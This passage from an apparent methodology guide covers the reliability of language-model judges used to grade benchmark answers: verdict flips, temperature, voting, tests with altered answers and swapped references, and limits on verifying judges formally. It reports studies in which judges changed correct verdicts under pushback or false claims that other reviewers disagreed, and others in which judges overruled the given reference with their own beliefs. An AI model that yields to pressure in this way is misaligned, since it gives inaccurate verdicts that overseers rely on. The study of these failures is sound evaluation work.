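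Inconsistent verdicts matter more for pass/fail gates, where a single verdict may decide what happens next. Suppose a company releases a model only if it passes seven borderline safety tests, and the judge passes each of them 90% of the time. The model will pass all seven on 48% of attempts, so a team that tries again after a failure will probably succeed soon without changing anything. Lau raises a similar concern about companies that use a judge's score to route customers' queries, because two customers with the same problem could get different treatment.

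Inconsistent verdicts also add noise when they are used to train a model. Many training methods have a model answer the same question several times and then reinforce the answers that scored above average. If eight answers are equally good and the judge accepts each with a probability of 60%, it will accept about five and reject three. Training then reinforces the five, although they are no better than the others. Over many questions these random errors mostly cancel out, but they slow learning. A judge that accepts the same kind of wrong answer every time does more harm, because training keeps reinforcing that mistake.

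### The case against temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero can hide near-ties, just as a deterministic server can. A judge that assigns a 55% probability to "correct" will nearly always return "correct", so the result looks the same as when it assigns 99%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) argues on statistical grounds against lowering the temperature, in its section "Don't touch the thermostat!". The argument is about the model being tested, so applying it to a judge takes some care.

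Miller splits the variance of a model's scores into two parts. The first comes from differences between questions, and the second from random variation when the model answers the same question again. Averaging several answers per question shrinks only the second part.

Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions on a true/false test. The variance between questions is 1/12, and random variation between runs on the same question adds 1/6 on average. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the random variation but triples the variance between questions to 1/4.

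With one answer per question, the total is 1/4 at either temperature, so temperature zero has gained nothing. With *K* answers per question at temperature 1, the total is

$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{6K}$$

Four answers per question therefore halve the variance, from 1/4 to 1/8. At temperature zero, repeating the question leaves the variance at 1/4.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. If the model's chances of getting each question right are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it gets 2/3 of the questions right at temperature 1. At temperature zero it gets 3/4 right, because 3/4 of the chances are above 1/2.

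The argument for sampling at temperature 1 holds for a judge's overall score but not for its individual verdicts. Suppose a judge assigns a 55% probability to "correct" for each of 100 borderline answers, and 55 of them really are correct. At temperature zero it accepts all 100, so 45 verdicts are wrong and the count is 100 instead of 55. At temperature 1 it accepts about 55, so the count is about right, but it picks them at random and gets about 50 verdicts wrong.

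The example assumes that the judge's probabilities are accurate. If 90 of the 100 answers are correct, temperature zero also gives a more accurate total. The only way to tell which situation applies is to check some of the answers by hand.

When a model answers with a single token, Miller prefers to read that token's probability instead of sampling. A judge that replies with one letter could record 0.55 for each borderline answer, which removes sampling noise from the total and keeps a record of the judge's uncertainty. The method doesn't work for judges that reason before answering, and it requires the provider to reveal token probabilities. According to *Reliability without Validity*, most of the providers in its study did not reveal them.

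A workable compromise is to publish the verdicts given at temperature zero and rerun the judge a few times at a higher temperature only to find doubtful answers, as Haas and colleagues did with SimpleQA's grader.

### What voting can and cannot fix

Grading each answer several times and taking the most common verdict is the usual remedy for changing verdicts. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) does this with a yes/no judge of correctness, sending each query in a fresh context so that the votes are independent. If each vote is right with probability *p*, a majority of *K* votes (with *K* odd) is right with probability

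$$\sum_{k=(K+1)/2}^{K} \binom{K}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{K-k}$$

| Chance that one verdict is right | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |

Taking five votes nearly eliminates occasional errors but helps little when the judge's verdicts are almost evenly split. If the judge is right on 60% of runs, raising that to 95% would take about 65 votes. In the bottom two rows, where the judge is wrong more often than right, voting makes the result worse.

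Yagubyan found the same pattern at temperature 1 by measuring how many votes it took to match the majority of all 50 runs with 95% probability. The average was 11. Pairs with a clear winner needed three votes, while 50 were not enough for close pairs. The votes were compared with the judge's own majority, so matching it counted as a success even if that majority was wrong.

The table can mislead anyone who knows only a judge's average accuracy. If a judge has a 90% chance of grading each answer correctly on every run, a majority vote over five runs raises its accuracy to 99.1%. Another judge might always grade 84 answers in 100 correctly, always get 6 wrong, and have a 60% chance of being right on each of the other 10. Its average accuracy on a single run is also 90%, but a five-run vote raises that only to 90.8%.

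The flip rate helps tell these two judges apart. It would be 18% for the first and 4.8% for the second, which is close to what Ayyagari measured for Gemini. When a judge makes many errors but rarely changes its verdicts, most of its errors must be consistent.

The flip rate also limits how much voting can help. On any one answer, voting can at best remove the minority verdicts, and their share is never larger than the flip rate. A judge with a flip rate of 3% can therefore gain at most three percentage points of accuracy, regardless of the number of votes. On a deterministic server the gain is zero, because all the votes are the same.

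*Reliability without Validity* gives an example of a judge that is consistent but often wrong. Qwen3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability of any judge in the study, 0.992 on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, it matched the correct label on only 64.5% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.289, partly because it favoured one position regardless of what the answers contained. It scored 0.192 on the study's measure of position bias, where 0 means that a judge chooses the first position half the time and 0.5 means that it always chooses the same position.

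Judges that grade a single answer against a reference have no position bias, but they do have other consistent biases. The judges that Thakur and colleagues tested accepted most underspecified answers, and if asked five times, they would probably have made the same mistake each time.

Lau argues that even a consistently wrong judge has some value, because users who know it is wrong can disregard it. But they can only know that if somebody has compared its verdicts with the correct ones, which re-running the judge doesn't do.

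### A procedure for re-running a judge

The number of runs needed depends on the purpose. Two runs on 1,000 answers are enough to estimate a flip rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. Finding out which answers change takes more runs. If an answer gets the less common verdict one time in five, five runs have a 67% chance of showing both verdicts, and ten runs have an 89% chance. *Reliability without Validity* recommends at least three runs, Ayyagari at least five and Yagubyan at least ten.

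Running the judge five times on identical inputs is a sensible default for a benchmark of ordinary size and needn't cost much. Ayyagari's two pilot studies involved about 3,700 judge calls and cost around $33.

1. Save the candidate answers, and grade all of them (or a random sample of at least 500) five times with the same settings. Turn off stored replies. If the provider offers no way to do this, add a meaningless string to each prompt, and note that it may itself change a few verdicts.
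2. Spread the runs over different times of day, because the load on the server can affect the arithmetic.
3. Count unreadable replies separately, and calculate each answer's flip rate from the verdicts that remain.
4. Report the score from every run, the overall flip rate, the share of answers that ever changed and the flip rate among those. State the number of runs next to them.
5. Compare the spread of the scores with $\sqrt{F/(2n)}$. If the scores vary much more than that, the verdicts are moving together, and the likely cause is a change in the model or the software between runs.
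6. Grade the answers that changed another ten times and use the majority verdict. Have a person read any that still split 10 to 5 or closer. If they turn on an unclear grading rule, rewrite the rule and regrade everything.
7. After any edit to the prompt, count how many verdicts changed and compare that with the number that change when nothing is edited, as Yorke did.
8. Publish the verdict on every answer in every run, so that other researchers can calculate whichever flip rate they need.

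## Testing the judge on cases with a known verdict

Re-running a judge shows how often its verdicts change, but a judge can make the same mistake on every run. To find those mistakes, researchers give it answers they already know to be correct or incorrect. Each answer must be clearly correct or incorrect under the grading rules, because neither verdict on a borderline answer would count as an error.

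### Changing one thing at a time

A few dozen questions with trusted reference answers are enough for a useful test. For each question, the researcher writes one answer that differs from the reference but is still correct, and another that differs in a way that makes it wrong. The judge should accept the first and reject the second.

| Reference | Harmless variant | Altered answer |
|---|---|---|
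| October 23, 2018 | 23 October 2018 | October 24, 2018 |
| 7.16 mm | 0.716 cm | 7.16 cm |
| 3, 5, 8 (in any order) | 8, 3, 5 | 3, 5, 9 |
| $x^2 - 1$ | $(x-1)(x+1)$ | $(x-1)^2$ |
| Wout Weghorst | It was Wout Weghorst who scored. | It was Virgil van Dijk who scored. |

In metamorphic testing, software engineers change a program's input and check whether the output changes as it should. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives the example that a language model's output should stay the same when its input is paraphrased. According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a framework called CheckList pioneered tests for language software, both those where the output should stay the same and those where it should change. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) applies both kinds to judges. Some of its tests rewrite a response so that it clearly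 breaks the rules, while others change only the layout or wording.

A judge needs to both accept harmless variants of a correct answer and reject answers altered to be wrong. It could pass the first half of the test by accepting everything, or the second by rejecting everything.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on changes that should alter the verdict. It used 493 pairs of responses, in which one response met a stated requirement and the other broke it. The judge got both right in 37.7% of pairs and both wrong in 17.8%, and gave the two responses the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each response would give 25%, 25% and 50%, so the judge did only a little better than chance. The judge had no reference answers, which made the task harder than answer matching.

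Altered answers need checking before use. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) checks, among other things, that the new value is of the same type as the old one and that the right answer changes. The original value must also be removed throughout the text. An answer that says "October 24" in one sentence and "the 23rd" in the next contradicts itself, so the test no longer has a clear verdict.

The researcher should also count errors rather than changed verdicts. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) replaced each reference with the reference for a different question, and on one dataset the judges changed between a third and a half of their verdicts. Many of those changes may have been right, because an answer that matched the old reference would usually not match the new one. With harmless variants, some verdicts would have changed even without the variant, so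 the researcher should compare the rate of changed verdicts with the judge's flip rate.

The same test works on rule-based graders. *Checking the Checkers* reports an audit in which four configurations of such graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of them. In one configuration, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation and would be easy to fix. The audit also found a grader that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, as a grader with a tolerance of 0.01% would.

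### Giving the judge a wrong reference

Lee and colleagues altered the reference rather than the candidate answer. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced the original reference, Shere Khan, with Bing Russell, an American actor. GPT-4o wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference.

Pairing each of the two references with each of the two answers gives four cases. The right verdict is "correct" whenever the answer matches the reference given to the judge, even if both are false. The researchers checked the swaps and the answers by hand.

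Lee and colleagues used 452 questions from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time, and 1,000 from each of three other datasets, including SciQ, a set of science questions. In a random swap, they replaced the reference answer with one from another question with the same type of answer, such as a person or a number. In a plausible swap, they replaced it with a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. They kept only swapped references that contradicted what the judges would have answered. Thirteen judges graded the answers at temperature zero with SimpleQA's grading prompt.

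The table shows how often four of the judges gave the right verdict on SciQ with random swaps.

| Reference | Answer | Right verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | correct | 96.3% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| original | swapped | incorrect | 97.6% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| swapped | original | incorrect | 85.5% | 91.8% | 91.2% | 24.0% |
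| swapped | swapped | correct | 14.0% | 98.8% | 18.3% | 92.7% |

The main measure is accuracy under each kind of reference. For *N* questions and reference *a* (original or swapped), it is

$$\text{ACC}^a = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\text{right on the original answer} + \text{right on the swapped answer}\big)$$

where each term is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. This is the average of two rows in the table. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the swapped ones, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. (The rows for GPT-4o imply 97.0% rather than 98.5%, a small inconsistency in the paper.)

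A judge that rejected every answer would have an accuracy of 49.8%, and GPT-4o came close to doing that. It rejected 86% of the answers that matched the swapped reference. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B had a similar accuracy, 58.3%, but made the opposite mistake. It accepted most answers that matched the reference, but also accepted 76% of the true answers that contradicted the reference.

GPT-4o also lost 27 to 37 points on the other three datasets with random swaps, while GPT-5 lost less than 3. Lee and colleagues' figures for GPT-5 don't support their conclusion that all judges suffer substantial drops and that greater capability does not remove the problem. Among the ordinary Qwen models, though, larger ones were sometimes more affected than smaller ones.

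### Why judges reject answers that match

Lee and colleagues argue that the errors come from the judge's own knowledge. In one experiment, they picked questions that the judge answered differently from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. On one dataset, the gap between original and swapped references almost disappeared, which suggests the judges had understood the task and the format.

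Two other patterns support the same conclusion. Judges made more errors when the wrong reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. They also made more errors on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones, which models are less certain about from their training.

Disagreement between the reference and the judge does not seem to be enough to cause the worst errors. In the experiment with the judges' own answers, the original reference contradicted the judge, yet judges graded about as well against it. Plausible swaps also contradicted the judges' knowledge but did much less damage than random ones. Llama-3.3-70B lost 33.4 points on one dataset with random swaps and only 3.5 with plausible ones. The worst errors probably require a reference that is obviously absurd, or a fact on which the judge is very confident.

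Changing the prompt helped only partly. The figures below are the points of accuracy that GPT-4o lost when the references were swapped. PopQA consists largely of "who" questions.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Given examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
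| Told to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Told to reason first, majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Asking for reasoning helped with plausible swaps on all four datasets but made results worse with random swaps on three of them. On SciQ, accuracy fell by 66.2 points, so it was at most 33.8% with swapped references. GPT-4o would have scored 50% by rejecting everything. To score as low as it did, it must have accepted the true answer at least 32% of the time, compared with 14.5% under the standard prompt. Voting hardly changed this.

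The researchers read 50 random-swap cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge's reasoning relied on facts that contradicted the reference. In the Mowgli case, the answer and the reference were both "Bing Russell", but GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the answer incorrect. Writing out its reasoning gave the model room to recall facts, which the task did not call for. The 50 cases show how this happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the researchers picked only cases where reasoning had done harm.

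Models trained to reason did better than GPT-4o did when it was told to reason. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 85.2% on SciQ with random swaps, while the ordinary version scored 49.3%.

### Should a judge overrule a wrong reference?

Lee and colleagues count every departure from the reference as an error. This may seem harsh, because some benchmark references are wrong and a judge that follows them penalises correct answers.

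There are good reasons to follow the reference anyway. It may be more recent than the judge's training data, and some benchmarks use false premises on purpose. If judges overruled references, two labs using different judges could get different scores for the same answers because one judge was more accurate about football. A judge might also make the same factual error as the model it was grading, especially if the same company had trained both.

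GPT-4o's behaviour is hard to defend, whether a judge is supposed to follow a wrong reference or correct it. It rejected 86% of the answers that matched the reference and 85.5% of the true answers, so a model could hardly get credit for such a question whatever it answered.

If the judge has a separate field for flagging a reference that looks wrong, it can still grade against that reference, and a person can regrade the answers if the reference turns out to be wrong.

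Judges sometimes overrule unaltered references too. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), researchers checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error, on the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The answer said the two characters have no names. The researchers counted this as correct for the most obvious reading of the question, although the girl in the book is called Sally. The reference was for a different reading, but the judge ignored it and accepted the answer.

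Plausible swaps test a judge better than random ones, because real mistakes in references usually look believable. With plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o fell from 99.1% to 77.1% and GPT-5 from 99.4% to 98.1%.

### Which types of answer cause the most errors

A test set should contain more answers that judges find difficult. Two of the projects mentioned earlier broke their results down by type of answer. The balanced set from Yan and colleagues consists of fairly ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues built their test from 2,817 responses, mostly ones on which earlier judges had disagreed. Both teams tested GPT-4o (in slightly different versions) and the largest CompassVerifier model. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts.

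| Type of answer | Ordinary: GPT-4o | Ordinary: CompassVerifier | Disputed: GPT-4o | Disputed: CompassVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 3.2% | 3.2% | 20.0% | 3.8% |
| Number | 5.2% | 5.8% | 36.4% | 19.1% |
| Formula or expression | 9.8% | 10.2% | 32.8% | 20.1% |
| Short text | 9.2% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 11.6% |
| Sequence | – | – | 13.2% | 6.8% |
| Several sub-questions | – | – | 36.3% | 6.4% |
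| Yes or no | – | – | 34.8% | 4.3% |

CompassVerifier has an advantage on the disputed answers but not on the ordinary ones. Its training data came from the same collection as the disputed answers, which probably helped. But on the hard set from Yan and colleagues, it also gave wrong verdicts less often than GPT-4o (12.1% against 27.4%), so the training seems to help with difficult cases in general.

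Part of the difference between the two halves of the table may come from the prompts. Yan and colleagues asked judges to analyse the answer before giving a verdict, while Liu and colleagues asked for the verdict directly. It is hard to tell whether two long formulas are equal without working it out.

Sequences look easy only because most of the candidate sequences were wrong. Liu and colleagues also report F1, a score that gives no credit for rejecting wrong answers:

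$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct answers accepted}}{2 \times \text{correct answers accepted} + \text{all wrong verdicts}}$$

GPT-4o gave about 62 wrong verdicts on 468 sequences, and its F1 was 35.4%, so it correctly accepted only about 17 sequences. A judge that rejected every sequence would have been right at least 83% of the time, close to GPT-4o's accuracy of 86.8%. On formulas, GPT-4o's F1 was 11.0%, which means it accepted about seven correct formulas out of 343 responses.

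Yan and colleagues also divide each type into finer categories, which help show where to look for errors. GPT-4o misjudged 21.9% of equations, 15.4% of formulas, 14.7% of texts that had to match in meaning, and 12.9% of answers with several numbers, but only 1.8% of answers to questions with a single correct option. These rates are uncertain because the categories are small. The equation figure seems to rest on 64 responses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%.

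Some judges have also accepted replies that contain no answer, though training on invalid replies helps, as it did for CompassVerifier.

The known verdicts can themselves be wrong. Yan and colleagues show four cases in which an open-weight OpenAI judge disagreed with the human label. In one, the reference gives a lower bound of $(\sqrt5+1)/2$ and the candidate gives $\sqrt{(3+\sqrt5)/2}$. The judge squared the reference, found the two were equal and accepted the answer. Its algebra is right, but the human label for the answer is "incorrect". In another case, the question is what colour Lily is, and the reference is "yellow". The candidate says that Lily may be yellow but that this isn't stated in the text. The judge rejected this answer and the human graders accepted it, although many people would agree with the judge. Every disagreement is therefore worth rereading before counting it against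 the judge.

### Newer judges under random text, reordering and pushback

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine judges on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a reply is safe or whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed for four judges released in 2026. These rates are probably higher than in answer matching, because none of the tasks involved checking whether an answer was correct and most of the items were borderline. They are still useful for comparing kinds of disturbance.

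| Judge | Identical runs | Random text added | Two arguments reordered | Pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.1% | 5.7% | 2.7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 21% |

The researchers added 64 random characters to the prompts, with an instruction to ignore them. They did not reword the prompts, because paraphrasing a safety policy can change what it forbids. For GPT-5.4, the added characters changed verdicts about as often as running the judge again did. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate of changed verdicts rose from 2.1% to 5.7%. Reordering two opposing arguments changed few verdicts. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* likewise found no order effect for Claude Opus 4.6 on two datasets and a small one on a third.

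Pushback had a much larger effect. The researchers disputed the judge's verdicts for up to ten turns, and the last column averages six ways of doing so. Among two-way verdicts, such as safe or unsafe, a single expression of mild doubt changed 14.0%, and a false claim that three other reviewers disagreed changed 32.3%. (The paper's worked example, in which this claim changes four of five verdicts, uses hypothetical items.) When another model argued with the judge for ten turns, 54.5% changed. The study's higher figures of 62% to 91% for this test count a verdict as changed if any one of three persuading models succeeded.

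Choosing borderline items raised some of these rates. On a random sample from one safety dataset, scripted pushback changed 12% to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the selected borderline items.

After scripted pushback, accuracy fell overall, and 56% to 63% of the changed verdicts moved away from the right label. The study treats these percentages as evidence that pressure corrupts verdicts, but random changes could also produce them. If a judge choosing between two labels starts out right on 60% of items and then changes verdicts at random, 60% of the changes will be from right to wrong.

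Judges that grade benchmark answers normally give one verdict and receive no reply, so pushback matters mainly when someone can appeal a grade or when a script asks the judge "Are you sure?" as a double check. These results suggest leaving out the double check.

In the study, the best predictor of which items were unstable was how much the nine judges disagreed in their first verdicts. This disagreement had an average correlation of 0.59 with later changes, compared with 0.42 for changes between identical runs. Running several judges once may therefore find more of the doubtful cases than running one judge many times.

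Strong judges can agree almost completely when the answers are easy to compare. For *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 graded the same 1,116 answers written by Gemini and disagreed on one. Gemini rejected that answer and GPT-5.5 accepted it, so Gemini showed no sign of favouring its own answers. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both judges made.

### A short test list

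The direction of the errors helps in deciding what to change. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.4 made 111 errors with one prompt and 33 with another. All but one of the 111 were the same kind of error, so the prompt was the obvious thing to fix.

If the judge both rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones, a single change to the prompt is less likely to help. When GPT-5.5 graded mathematical proofs for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), it made 95 false rejects and 112 false accepts. It was too strict in 94 of the false rejects, while the false accepts happened most often because it missed a gap in the logic. Telling it to be more lenient would probably have reduced the false rejects but increased the false accepts. False accepts may make up a larger share of small judges' errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), they accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors of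 the three best small judges.

Fifty cases for each test below will reveal any common failure. If the judge passes all 50, its failure rate could still be up to 6%, by the rule of three. It is best to set half the cases aside while editing the prompt, because a rule written to fix one case may not fix similar ones.

| Test | Right result | If the judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in another format, order or equivalent form | accept | add a rule with an example, convert the answer with code, or let the judge reason first |
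| Correct answer with one digit, name or unit changed | reject | make the judge write out the final answer before comparing, or use a stronger judge |
| List with one item missing | reject | compare the items with code |
| Correct answer with an irrelevant sentence added | accept | tell the judge to compare only the final answer |
| Plausible wrong reference, with an answer that matches it | accept | tell the judge to use only the reference, or try a newer reasoning model |
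| Plausible wrong reference, with the true answer | reject, and flag the reference | add a separate field for suspicious references |
| Reply that contains no answer | reject | check for an answer with code first, or use a judge trained on such replies |
| Same cases graded by a second strong judge | same verdicts | have a person read the disagreements |

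## Why nobody can state exactly what a judge will accept

A test list covers only the mistakes that somebody thought of. To predict every verdict, a researcher would need a description of the judge's accepted set, meaning all the answers it would mark correct for a given question. If *q* is the question, *r* the reference answer and *v* the verdict on a candidate answer *c*, the accepted set is

$$A(q, r) = \{\,c : v(q, r, c) = \text{correct}\,\}$$

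and the decision boundary is its edge.

Some rule-based graders have an accepted set that fits on one line. Suppose the reference answer is 9.81, the acceleration of a falling object in metres per second squared, and the grader accepts any number within 1% of it. Then

$$A = [9.7119,\ 9.9081]$$

This determines the verdict even for answers that nobody has submitted. The grader will accept 9.72 and reject 9.71, and anyone can check both verdicts by subtraction.

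A judge can have the same 1% rule in its prompt, but nobody can write down the full set of answers it accepts. It will almost certainly accept 9.8 and reject 12, but the only way to find out whether it accepts 9.71, "just under ten" or "9.81 m/s" is to run it on each one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token answers, so researchers can only test a sample of them.

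On a deterministic server, the judge's weights (the numbers it learned in training), prompt and software determine every verdict, so together they are, in a sense, a complete description of what it will accept. But people can only use them to compute one verdict at a time, and readable rules equivalent to the model could be far longer than the model itself. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves this for a simplified form of the transformer, the design behind most language models. For some of these transformers, the shortest equivalent formula in a standard logic is exponentially larger than the model.

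The proof uses a series of fairly small transformers, and the shortest text each one accepts has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. For *n* = 6, that is about 18 billion billion symbols, so a tester who tried ordinary texts would see only rejections. A trained judge is very unlikely to behave like this, but the example shows that a model's size puts little limit on how complicated its accepted set can be.

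### A proof needs a definition of "correct"

In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement on every possible input. The obvious requirement for a judge is that it accepts all the correct answers and no others. Proving this requires an exact definition of the correct answers. For 9.81, the definition could be the 1% rule, but ordinary code can apply that rule without a judge. Researchers use judges for names, phrases and explanations because nobody has an exact definition of which of these answers are correct.

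Harmful replies also have no complete formal definition, so *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves results relative to a checker that the user chooses, such as a program that looks for leaked email addresses. The checker can be a language model judge if it runs deterministically. The proof then treats the judge's verdicts as the definition of "harmful", so it can't reveal mistakes in them.

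Narrower requirements are easy to state, but proving them takes a lot of work. For example, adding a full stop to an answer should never change the verdict, and a judge whose reference answer is 9.81 should never accept a bare number above 20. A proof of either would cover far more answers than anyone could test, though it would leave most of the boundary between accepted and rejected answers undescribed.

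### The cost of a proof

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of networks built from ReLUs is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ on/off combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

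Their own method avoids most of the combinations in practice. They used it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 8 layers and 300 ReLUs. Among other properties, they proved that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The inputs were a few numbers describing the two aircraft, so "far enough away" had an exact meaning. By contrast, a judge reads free text, and even a small judge model has billions of weights.

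*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether a transformer's accepted set contains anything at all, which is the most basic question about such a set. For a broad class of transformers the question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. It is decidable for real judges, because they read texts of limited length and store each number in a fixed number of bits, but it is still hard. With a limit on length, the problem is NP-complete if one measures running time against the limit itself, and harder if one measures it against the number of digits needed to write the limit down.

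Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that, for their simplified transformers, the memory needed to answer the question can grow exponentially with the size of the model. The same holds for deciding whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts. A researcher whose judge model is about to be withdrawn would want to know whether its replacement accepts the same answers.

These results concern the worst case. The hard examples are transformers that encode puzzles or enormous counters, and a trained judge may be much easier to analyse. The results rule out a practical method that works on every model, but they don't rule out a proof about a particular model. Both studies cover transformers that read a text and return a single verdict, like a judge that replies with one letter. A judge that writes out its reasoning first is unlikely to be easier to analyse.

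### What certificates covered by 2026

Proofs about every input in a range were still limited to very small transformers. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) certified that small changes to an image's pixels could not change the label, but its models had only one transformer block, whereas language models have dozens. When the models had to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1 and the pixel changes were fairly large, the method certified 77.8% of the images the model had classified correctly, up from 20.3% with an earlier method. With all ten digits and the same size of change, it certified 1.2%.

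*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) cites only two works on verifying transformers, both about robustness to small changes. According to Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, the guarantees available for large language models cover things around the model, such as filters, samples of prompts or records of its actions.

Wadhwa and colleagues came closer to what a user of judges would want. Their method works on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and bounds the probability that the reply to one prompt passes a check. It builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one. When a reply is complete, the checker labels it. At any point,

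$$\text{total probability of replies that pass} \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - \text{total probability of replies that fail}$$

Suppose the method ran on a judge, with a check that reads the verdict. If the replies found so far that end in "correct" have a total probability of 0.60, and those that end in "incorrect" have 0.25, the judge accepts this answer with a probability between 0.60 and 0.75. The remaining 0.15 belongs to replies that the search has not finished. These bounds are certain, unlike an estimate from repeated runs. They don't require a definition of a correct answer, because they only describe what the judge will do.

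The tests used replies of at most 16 or 32 tokens, and the number of possible replies grows very quickly with length. In a test on computer code, which used 300 prompts for each of five models, the method could not determine in 46% of cases whether the probability of a safe reply was above or below 90%. A judge that writes a few hundred tokens of reasoning would be much harder to analyse. The method isn't needed for a judge that answers with only A or B, because a single pass through the model gives the probability of each letter.

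The certificate also requires access to the model's token probabilities and assumes sampling at temperature 1. Most importantly, it covers only one prompt, and therefore one candidate answer, so a certificate for "9.72" gives no guarantee about "9.73". *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also works on one prompt at a time, and it gives only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, which can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

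### A judge behind an API is not one fixed function

A proof about a judge would hold only for one set of weights, one prompt and one order of arithmetic. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that their results for fixed-precision models assume a fixed order. A company's server may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling, and many new models also sample their replies. Each answer then has a probability of being accepted, so defining the set of accepted answers requires a threshold, such as acceptance on at least half of the judge's runs.

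The model can change too. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, had four models sort rules into two categories, then repeated this months later. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 gave the same label 97.2%, 99.0% and 99.4% of the time, respectively. Claude Sonnet's labels did not reproduce, and its version had changed between the two runs. Rhodes could not rebuild the original panel because the provider had retired that version of Sonnet and the alias used for GPT-4o did not identify its exact version.

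Researchers who run an open-weight judge on a deterministic server avoid this problem. Their judge accepts the same set of answers until they change the setup, although they still can't say exactly what that set contains.

### Asking the judge where its boundary is

It would help if a judge could describe its own boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can describe their own boundaries, though on prediction tasks rather than grading. In one task, seven models predicted from age and education alone whether a person earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers could map each model's boundary completely by asking for a prediction on every one. They then asked the model to edit a person's details so that its own prediction would flip, and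 checked in a fresh conversation whether the prediction did flip.

The edits nearly always worked, but they were usually much larger than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%, because most edits were now too small. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest edit only 15% of the time.

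In a check with Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt, so an unstable boundary doesn't explain the failures. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, although more capable models had no clear advantage in the study.

If a researcher asks a judge how far an answer may be from 9.81, the judge may well repeat the 1% tolerance in its instructions and still accept 9.70, which is 1.1% off. Testing answers to find part of the boundary is more reliable than asking. Grading every value from 9.50 to 10.10 in steps of 0.01 takes 61 runs and shows where the verdict changes. These results apply only to bare numbers with two decimals, and "about 9.7" might get a different verdict from "9.70".

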